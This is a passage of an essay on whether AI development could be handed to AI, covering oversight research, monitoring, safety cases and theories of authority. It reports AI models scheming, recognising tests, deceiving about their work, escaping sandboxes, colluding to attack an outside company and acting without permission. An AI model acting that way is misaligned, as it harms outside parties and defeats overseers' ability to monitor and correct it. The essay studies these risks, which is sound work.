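But random guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers had chosen topics and participants so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief. Debate corrected many of these beliefs but did not make people good judges. The single adviser defended the false statement as often as the true one, as in the earlier studies that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes. An adviser that is right 95% of the time would be much more useful, though people would find its errors harder to notice.

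Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion was riskier because, on panels whose members were alike, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened on more varied panels.

If debate is used to supervise thousands of agents, AI systems will have to do much of the judging, and the results with AI judges are worse. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. It seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

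*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model answered a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a second model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. Those were the only three in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the only three in which the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

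Where the critic helped, judges approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the veto calculation, this means a higher $c$ with about the same $f$. If the overseer in the earlier example caught 40% of bad proposals instead of 30%, the veto would be worthwhile once $L$ exceeded about 125 times $K$. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so a company could save money by leaving out the rest of the debate. However, five combinations are a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers. They don't know whether the method works where a weaker judge would be needed most.

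Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two AI advisers try to settle their disagreement step by step. The procedure raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. Perhaps stronger judges can learn from a conflict that confuses weaker ones. The danger is that if both advisers agree on a wrong answer, neither will point out the mistake to the judge.

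### Training a stronger system with a weaker one

People can also supervise a stronger system by training it, instead of judging its proposals one at a time. OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns tested an analogy for this in 2023, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, the method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, and measure how well it does.
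2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 90%, the method has recovered half of the 30-point gap, and the large model outperforms the small model that labeled its training data.

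This is possible because the large model has already learned a lot before it sees the labels. It may have a good idea of what makes a review fake, for example, so the labels only need to indicate that this is what the teacher is looking for. If the teacher's mistakes are random, they don't form a pattern the large model could easily learn. But if the teacher always mistakes confident writing for truth, the large model may learn to make the same mistake. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, which helps when it is right to disagree with its teacher and does harm when it isn't.

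The method can fail when the new examples are unlike those the weak supervisor learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested it on images with 19 kinds of corruption, and for 11 of them the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor. Human supervisors of AI development would regularly be in a similar position, because they would have to judge each new generation of systems after learning to judge the previous one.

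Nobody could be sure that the method had worked, either. To calculate the PGR, researchers need the correct answers for the third step, and people wouldn't have those for questions that only a superintelligence could answer.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be before oversight fails. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a "Houdini" that tries to evade it, and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If $E_G$ and $E_H$ are the two ratings, the Guard's chance of winning is

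$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should therefore win one game in eleven. But a model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured how the rating depends on general ability in four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify the traitor among them. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In the backdoor game, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the code. In the wargame, a fictional AI tries to escape from the company that built it while another AI monitors it.

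From these measurements they calculated how well a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger system, would do if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With the best number of steps for each game, the chance that oversight succeeds at every step is:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
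| Wargame | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All four figures get worse as the gap widens. These are poor odds for anyone who hopes to supervise a superintelligence through a chain of handovers.

These results are also very uncertain. The researchers told the models to play their parts, so the results may be weak evidence of how a system that really wanted to escape would behave. The researchers measured single games and used fitted lines to calculate the results for chains. All the overseers were AI models that are now old.

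The differences between the games may be more informative than the percentages. In Mafia, greater general ability helped the Guards more than the traitors. In the backdoor game, it helped the attackers more. Abler attackers were more likely to write flaws that worked, but they were no better at hiding them. Whether a weaker overseer succeeds therefore depends on the rules of the contest as well as the difference in ability. A prison guard can control cleverer prisoners because the guard has the keys. Similarly, people could improve their chances by restricting what an AI can access, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, or by refusing to act on any proposal that comes without a proof or test they can check themselves.

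### What approving does to the people who approve

The veto calculation assumes that $c$ is fixed, but a reviewer who approves proposals all day may get worse at reviewing them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. An agent can also produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them.

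The other danger is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when something goes wrong and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues fear that the same will happen to people who supervise AI agents, and that newcomers may never acquire the skills. A programmer who has never had to find a difficult bug will probably not recognise one in an agent's code.

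Poor oversight could also make the AI worse. Agents trained on the approvals of tired people may learn to write confident summaries that such people approve quickly. The approval rate would rise, and managers might conclude that the agents had improved.

Eventually the approval may become a formality. If a reviewer approves everything, $c$ and $f$ are both zero, so the veto has no effect in the calculation. In practice it can do harm, because others may take more risks if they believe someone is checking.

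The paper argues for a position and doesn't report a new experiment, so it is hard to judge from it how far this has already happened. Some of its evidence is programmers' own accounts of their work, and Mitchell and colleagues describe other findings as initial. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That makes adaptation harder, but people may still learn to do it, especially if they get the kind of feedback that was missing from most of the team experiments.

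Their remedies are meant to keep reviewers independent, alert and competent. Reviewers could write down their own decision before they see the AI's, or look at a complete batch of related changes instead of approving each small step. They could also take breaks and move regularly between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also favour planting known errors, the test that Pistillo and colleagues suggested for managers. This would give a company an estimate of $c$, at least for the kinds of error that people know how to plant.

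To keep their skills, reviewers would also have to do some of the work regularly without AI. A company would be paying people to work more slowly, and often less well, than its own systems so that they could still recognise a bad proposal. If the systems went a year without a serious mistake, this practice would look like a waste of money and be one of the easiest costs to cut.

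## Can an AI be shown to deserve the trust?

Keeping reviewers in practice would matter less if a company could show that its AI deserved trust. Clymer's trust condition is that an AI be at least as trustworthy as the people it replaces. To meet it, the company would need evidence of what the AI is trying to do, which tests of ability don't provide.

### Intelligence and goals

In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to making paperclips even if it understood human ethics well enough to know that we would disapprove.

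A chess program illustrates the idea. One part works out where each move might lead, and another scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same skill to try to lose. Bostrom also drew on a view associated with David Hume, that beliefs don't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact about human suffering and still not care. Bostrom thought the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, because a machine might plan brilliantly without having the kind of rationality that includes being moral.

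The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that real AI systems are likely to have bad goals. A language model has no separate list of goals that someone could swap for another. Its abilities and tendencies come from the same training, much of it on human writing, and some combinations of the two may be far more likely than others. Still, if the thesis is true, we can't infer that a system shares our goals just because it is better than us at the work.

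One reply is that sufficiently intelligent beings would converge on moral truth. This requires three assumptions:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
3. Anyone who recognised them would be moved to act on them.

The third is especially hard to defend, because some people know that cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon offer a better version of the reply in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will surpass us at everything assumes a general intelligence, which should include the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only if "intelligence" means a narrower skill at achieving goals.

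A general intelligence could probably ask whether its goals are worth pursuing, but it would have to answer using the values it already had. A paperclip-maker might reflect carefully and conclude that paperclips were worth making. Even if all minds eventually converged on the same values, people would need to know that a particular system had reached them before handing anything over to it. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that AIs will discover moral truths, but he doesn't rely on convergence and asks for separate evidence that they aren't scheming.

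### When the system knows it is a test

Watching what an AI does may not reveal its aims, because good behaviour can have more than one cause. OpenAI compares the problem to an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The classifier seems to work as long as the sicker patients keep going to the same hospital. Similarly, a model may learn to do whatever it thinks its grader rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. Some reward-seekers might want approval for its own sake, while others might be scheming, meaning that they want approval so that people leave them unmodified and give them more influence.

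Both kinds would behave well whenever they thought a grader was watching. A model that recognises a test is said to have evaluation awareness, and this can make a test almost worthless. Suppose there is a probability $m$ that a model is misaligned, aligned models always pass a certain test, and misaligned ones pass with probability $s$. The probability that a model that passes is misaligned is

$$\frac{ms}{ms + (1 - m)}.$$

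Suppose the probability that a model is misaligned, $m$, is 10% before testing. If misaligned models pass only 20% of the time, a pass reduces that probability to about 2%. But suppose a misaligned model has a 90% chance of recognising the test, always passes when it does, and passes 20% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall chance of passing, $s$, is then 92%, and a pass reduces the probability of misalignment only to about 9%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the model would probably recognise them too.

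Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this effect in 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against scheming before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly breaking a rule, in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

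That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, but the models' written reasoning often included the idea that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected the result, the researchers edited the reasoning to add or remove that idea. The models took fewer covert actions when it was added and more when it was removed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

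One response is to make tests more realistic. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes simulations of an AI company in which a model helps with safety work. According to UK AISI, better simulations removed most of the clues in the model's surroundings that it was being tested, but the task itself could still reveal the test. When asked, models could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary harmless work.

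Tests of honesty may be hard to disguise because they have to include a tempting opportunity to be dishonest, and most programming jobs don't. But a model that can identify a test when asked might not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as evidence that models increasingly do recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. They also report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in actual use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as one called "Hacker-Opus". If tests can't detect deliberate misalignment, passing them is weak evidence that a model has none.

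Even a model that never recognised a test could pass by luck if it seldom misbehaved. If a model completes 10,000 tests without a bad action, its true rate of bad actions could still be about 3 in 10,000. A model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect record. Pistillo and colleagues' figures imply that agents on Anthropic's main internal platform produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At 3 in 10,000, 15,000 to 30,000 of those would contain a bad action.

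### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, it is easy to catch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is useful to a company deciding whether to hand over AI development because it offers some evidence of why a model behaved well, as well as whether it did.

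Some of the evidence on monitorability is reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often noticed that they were failing but couldn't stop. Models that struggle to control their reasoning in these simple ways will probably also struggle to keep a plot out of it.

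Larger models had more control, but control declined when models reasoned for longer or were trained with more reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The tasks tested whether models could follow odd instructions, which is only a proxy for whether they could hide a bad intention. A model that had learned to hide one particular thing could still have failed most of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't know why the scores are so low or whether they will stay low.

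Training can damage monitorability too. If graders reward reasoning that looks innocent, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is doing. Companies therefore try to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought, but OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its graders had seen it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage. It adds that Anthropic had the same problem in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models.

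The studies of control and accidental grading both concern models older than GPT-6 Astra. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a November 2026 statement that models have become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This is a serious problem for a staged handover, because people would become less able to see a model's reasons as they gave it more decisions to make.

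### What happened outside the tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI then found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to stay inside a sealed environment.

METR published its own short investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, rather than in stealing the answers.

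This looks more like reward-seeking than a bid for power. It still weakens the case for trusting AIs, because the agents harmed an outside company for something as trivial as a score. They also cooperated, which makes it harder to rely on Clymer's idea that AIs could police one another. But about 500 agents didn't take part, so even agents in the same test didn't all behave alike.

The incident also complicates the worry about evaluation awareness. These agents were in a test and behaved badly anyway, perhaps because they took it for a test of skill only. A model that behaves well when it thinks its honesty is being judged may behave differently when it thinks only results count.

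OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and that the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sealed environments alone. The company has added more monitoring and trains its leading models without live internet access. Monitoring has proved useful, but stopping a run after an alert can be slow. In September an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues report that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

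Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. It admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added new tests, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will break them. It reports an improvement and attributes it to changes in training. The improvement is encouraging, but a company can add such a test only after it has learned what to look for.

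GPT-6.1 Astra is a more favourable case for testing, because OpenAI found the problem in time to cancel the planned release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

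A newer model was therefore less aligned than its predecessor, as the orthogonality thesis allows. The tests worked, but they worked on a model that wasn't hiding its faults very well. OpenAI hopes to give the same base model further training and use it for later versions of GPT-6. That is reasonable if the training removes the fault. But if a company keeps retraining until a model passes, the test gets weaker. Suppose further training never fixes the underlying problem, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing anyway. After five versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

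$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

### From one generation to the next

An AI system that works on AI development might help design its replacement, so a hidden fault in it could do more harm than one in an ordinary product. The system could help choose or write the new model's training data, grade its answers, and run its safety tests, so the fault could affect both what the new model learns and whether anyone notices the problem. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation inherits the misalignment of the last and is more capable of acting on it.

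The older system need not intend any of this. If it grades answers and makes consistent mistakes, the next model may learn them, just as a strong model can learn a weak teacher's mistakes. Training data can also affect a model's behavior in unexpected ways. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed a tendency to cheat for rewards but contained no examples of it. The models cheated more or less depending on what the documents said. Hu and colleagues call this work preliminary, but it suggests that what one generation writes about AI could influence how the next behaves.

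Some influences may be invisible to a human reader. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so a company could reduce this risk by using unrelated systems to write and check training data. But it might be reluctant to if its newest system was far better than the others at the job.

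An AI that wanted its successor to share its goals might not know how to ensure that, just as people don't know how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. It could therefore be as worried as we are about building something more powerful than itself. This is a good reason to doubt that one strange goal would survive unchanged through many generations. But this is only limited reassurance for people, because a misaligned system could leave its successor misaligned in some new way just by doing careless safety work. The successive systems could all be misaligned even if they disagreed with one another about everything.

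Greenblatt hopes for the opposite result, in which AIs that start out well enough aligned make each generation better. This could happen through the same channels, since graders pass on their care as well as their faults. The first generation to do most of the work would therefore matter enormously, and people would have to judge it with the methods they have now.

Even if humans make the final decisions, an AI may still influence which successor they choose. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent trial at Anthropic in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour. The people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time, but it is hard to say how much the agents influenced them without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

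### Reasons for more confidence

Developers don't usually conclude that their models are dangerous. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview as low. A reviewer at Redwood Research agreed, but "substantially on priors", meaning largely because low risk already seemed likely before considering Anthropic's evidence. The reviewer thought the evidence was often weak. For instance, the model seemed unable to evade monitoring, but it may have recognised the tests and deliberately done badly, or the testers may not have brought out its full ability.

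Priors of this kind have some value, since people have used many AI models and none has caused a catastrophe. But the reviewer suggests that these risk assessments may depend mainly on the model's lack of skill at covert sabotage. If so, a low risk rating for today's models is little evidence about the safety of a system that outperforms people at everything. The same gains in ability that strengthen the case for putting AI in charge would weaken this reason for thinking it safe.

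Research on models' inner workings offers more lasting grounds for optimism. Probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, have identified strategic dishonesty missed by monitors that read only the model's answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more demanding exercise, in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers and asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

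This is much better than tests of behaviour alone would suggest. It also indicates that outside auditors will need far more access than companies usually give. But the researchers knew there was something to find, because they had put it there. When auditors find nothing in a real model, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find or they missed it. The model in the exercise was also far less capable than those now doing AI research. Nobody knows whether the same methods would work on a system that understood them better than its auditors did.

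Another argument is that the standard should be lower, because human developers are imperfectly aligned too. They want money, status and the approval of colleagues, and some disagree with the public about how much risk is acceptable. Companies don't demand proof of good character before they let an engineer work on a model, so on this view it would be unfair to demand it of an AI.

In some respects an AI is easier to trust than an employee. A company can put one model in the same situation thousands of times, read much of its reasoning and examine its internal activity, which it couldn't do with a job applicant. It can also keep a record of everything the model does and retrain the model if it finds a fault.

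We trust people partly because they are limited, and rarely because of what we know about their minds. An employee who wants to sabotage a project has to sleep, needs accomplices, and may go to prison. We also have long experience of what people tend to want, and even a dishonest engineer usually wants to keep living in a world with other people. An AI workforce of copies would have few of these limits, and we don't have the same experience of what such systems want. The comparison with human developers therefore supports requiring less proof that an AI can be trusted when it has limited access than when it is in charge.

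### What a safety case would have to prove

Other industries use safety cases to decide when the evidence is good enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to leading AI developers, who would have to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The developer has to make the argument, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead.

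In another paper from 2024, also called *Safety Cases*, Clymer and three colleagues distinguished four arguments that a developer could use:

- **Inability.** The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** The system might be able to cause one, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause one, but it wouldn't.
- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

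A handover removes most of these options. A system that can run AI development is capable of doing great harm, so its developer can't argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. Once it is in charge, human safeguards no longer control it. Deferring to AI advisers would require showing that the advisers are trustworthy. The developer would therefore have to rely on trustworthiness, which is the hardest of the four options to establish with present tests.

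In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

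Some of the evidence OpenAI's plan asks for concerns the model's alignment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers would check training data by hand as well as with AI, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. They would also measure how often a model recognises tests, and block further training if that rate exceeded a set threshold. Other requirements would limit the damage if alignment failed. Developers would attack their own sealed environments to find weaknesses, store records where no agent could alter them, and run monitors that can pause training automatically.

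The proposal would also let each of several senior managers veto a training run, and would count their handling of safety in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines. Developers would have to be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to write training data or grade other models, so that they could remove its influence. This addresses the danger of misalignment passing from one generation of models to the next, but it helps only after someone discovers the misalignment.

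Most of these measures support an argument from control. They are sensible for a company whose staff remain in charge, but they wouldn't justify putting the AI in charge. The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, up to public release.

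Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement if the company carried it out in full, but he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about relying on lists of known dangers because a more capable system might do something not listed. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. Counting these attempts would make the evidence much more informative about a model's aims, since a failed attempt shows the same intent as a successful one.

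Sean Heelan, quoted by Mowshowitz, objects that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company shouldn't train at all unless it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. An absolute guarantee may be too much to ask, because no airline could give one for safety. But passengers choose to fly, whereas Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

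Some of the evidence a safety case needs doesn't exist yet. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting bad behaviour for them to find. No company has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

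In November, Pachocki called for developers to agree in advance on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each new level of ability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. To go past the first level, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

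Fixing the requirement in advance would make it harder for a company to talk itself into a release. But perplexity measures only ability, so the agreement would be only as good as its measure of monitorability. The statement also warns that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding, so a developer who proved that its AI was trustworthy would still not have shown that people should let it take charge.

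## Does greater ability give a right to decide?

Even people who were sure that an AI was capable and trustworthy could ask why they had to obey it. That question is about authority, which the philosopher David Estlund defines in *Democratic Authority* (2007) as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. Authority differs from power, since a gang may control a street without anyone having a duty to obey it.

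### The expert and the boss

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people are better at recognising them. But he denies that this gives those people authority over everyone else. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know best whether a patient needs an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

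The argument that AI should have charge of AI development because it is best at it makes an inference of this kind. Its defenders can reply that they don't think AI already has authority, only that people should give it some. To answer them, Estlund needs his further principle that political authority must have a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race may rule another, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund argues that even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

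The same would be true of an AI that had discovered the moral truth, if reasonable people doubted that it had. They might all come to agree that it was the best at proving theorems, because anyone can have a proof checked. They seem much less likely to all agree that it was the best judge of how much danger the public should accept. Estlund's principle therefore counts against AI authority mostly on questions where people disagree about values. It doesn't favour humans as such, because the executives of AI companies have no better claim than an AI to settle those questions for everyone.

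Estlund thinks democracy satisfies his principle even though it often makes mistakes. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because a trial is a fairly good way of finding the truth and people can accept it as a procedure. Similarly, democracy has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified views could accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure. Proof that an AI decides better therefore wouldn't be enough to justify replacing democracy.

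Estlund's argument depends heavily on which views qualify, and he leaves the list open. If an AI had been right for decades, its supporters might call continued doubt unreasonable. Estlund also holds that people can come under an authority without consenting to it, if refusing would be wrong. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that this would bind people to expert procedures rather than democratic ones, because expert procedures better solve the problems that make refusal wrong. For example, if an AI could prevent a terrible pandemic, refusing to put it in charge might be wrong. Estlund can still say that some qualified people would reject the AI's claim to know best, but then his whole case rests on requiring that qualified people accept such claims.

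Viehoff's argument in *Authority and Expertise* does not depend on the requirement. He argues that an expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's unreliability, so it is unjustified if a policy of obeying the expert exposes them to much the same problem. People who can't tell a good safety plan from a bad one would have to tell a good AI from a bad one before putting it in charge of safety, and at present they can't do that reliably either. Better tests of alignment would weaken this objection, but Estlund's would remain as long as reasonable people disagreed.

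### Rule by the competent

John Stuart Mill defended a mild form of rule by the competent in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted to extend the vote widely, to women as well as men, and to give educated people several votes each, though not enough for them to outvote the rest of the community. A company could similarly give an AI more influence than an adviser without putting it in charge. If the AI had five votes on a board with eight people who had one vote each, it would need at least two of them to agree with it to win.

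Mill also denied that a perfect despot would be the best ruler, even one with the superhuman ability to manage a nation's affairs. He argued that people who decided nothing for themselves would become passive and their minds would stop developing. This is a reason not to put AI in charge of everything, even if it never made a mistake. The argument is weaker against putting AI in charge of AI development alone, since people could still exercise their judgement elsewhere.

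The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further than Mill. According to the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that ignorant and irrational citizens should not be allowed to vote, and that epistocracy, or rule by the well-informed, is less unjust than universal suffrage. He denies that he commits the expert/boss fallacy, because he claims only that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, not that experts deserve power. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right against incompetent voters.

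This is a good reply to Estlund, but it gives AI less support than it first seems to. Competence is a threshold, and a juror who understands the evidence doesn't become incompetent because someone cleverer is available. AI could therefore outperform people without disqualifying them. Some decisions might become so difficult that no human could make them competently, but that wouldn't by itself qualify an AI, especially one whose aims nobody could verify. If no human or AI could competently decide whether to release a dangerous system, Brennan's principle would be a reason not to release it.

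*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, but the paper gives another reason why greater expertise needn't bring greater authority. The available options may depend on who is choosing. A legislature might be able to introduce an expensive safety programme because people would cooperate with a law their representatives had passed, while they might resist the same programme if an AI ordered it. The legislature's second-best choice could then be better than anything the AI could achieve.

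### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is the most favourable of the leading theories to AI. Raz first proposed it decades ago, and Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, revised it in 2006. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its three conditions:

1. People act more in line with the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority's commands than if they don't. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
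2. On the matter in question, it is better for people to act on the right reasons than to decide for themselves.
3. The authority bases its commands on the reasons that apply to those people.

Suppose a safety committee makes the right decision 80% of the time on its own and would do so 90% of the time if it followed an AI, and that the mistakes are equally serious. The first condition then favours the AI. To get the improvement, the committee would have to follow the AI even when it disagreed. If it followed the AI only when it agreed, it would still be acting on its own judgement and be right 80% of the time.

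Raz's theory therefore gives a reason, missing from the original argument, why better performance could create a duty to obey. But the authority it supports can vary by person and by subject. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority over drug safety, though other people were. Likewise, an AI might have authority over which experiments a company runs but not over the company's goals. The third condition also denies authority to an AI that gives good orders merely to earn a high score.

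Raz's second condition protects autonomy. He thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives through their own choices, so an AI might have no authority to choose their careers or spouses even if it would choose better. Nobody's autonomy depends on choosing the cooling system for a data centre, but there is a much stronger case for people deciding themselves whether to create minds that could replace them in most of their work.

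Even there, the exception gives human control only limited support. It concerns people running their own lives, and at present a few executives make most of the important decisions about AI. Replacing those executives with an AI would take little autonomy from members of the public, who already have hardly any say. Anyone defending human control in this way has to extend Raz's exception to whole communities and argue that self-government is valuable even when someone else would govern better. That argument would also support taking many decisions away from AI companies.

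Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about whether people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but elsewhere he upheld a government's authority over people whose false beliefs would stop them from ever accepting it, such as Nazis and religious extremists. If authority must be knowable, an AI has none over people who cannot reliably confirm its superiority; otherwise, it could have authority even over people who had every reason to doubt it. The second view is little help in deciding on a handover, because people can act only on what they can find out.

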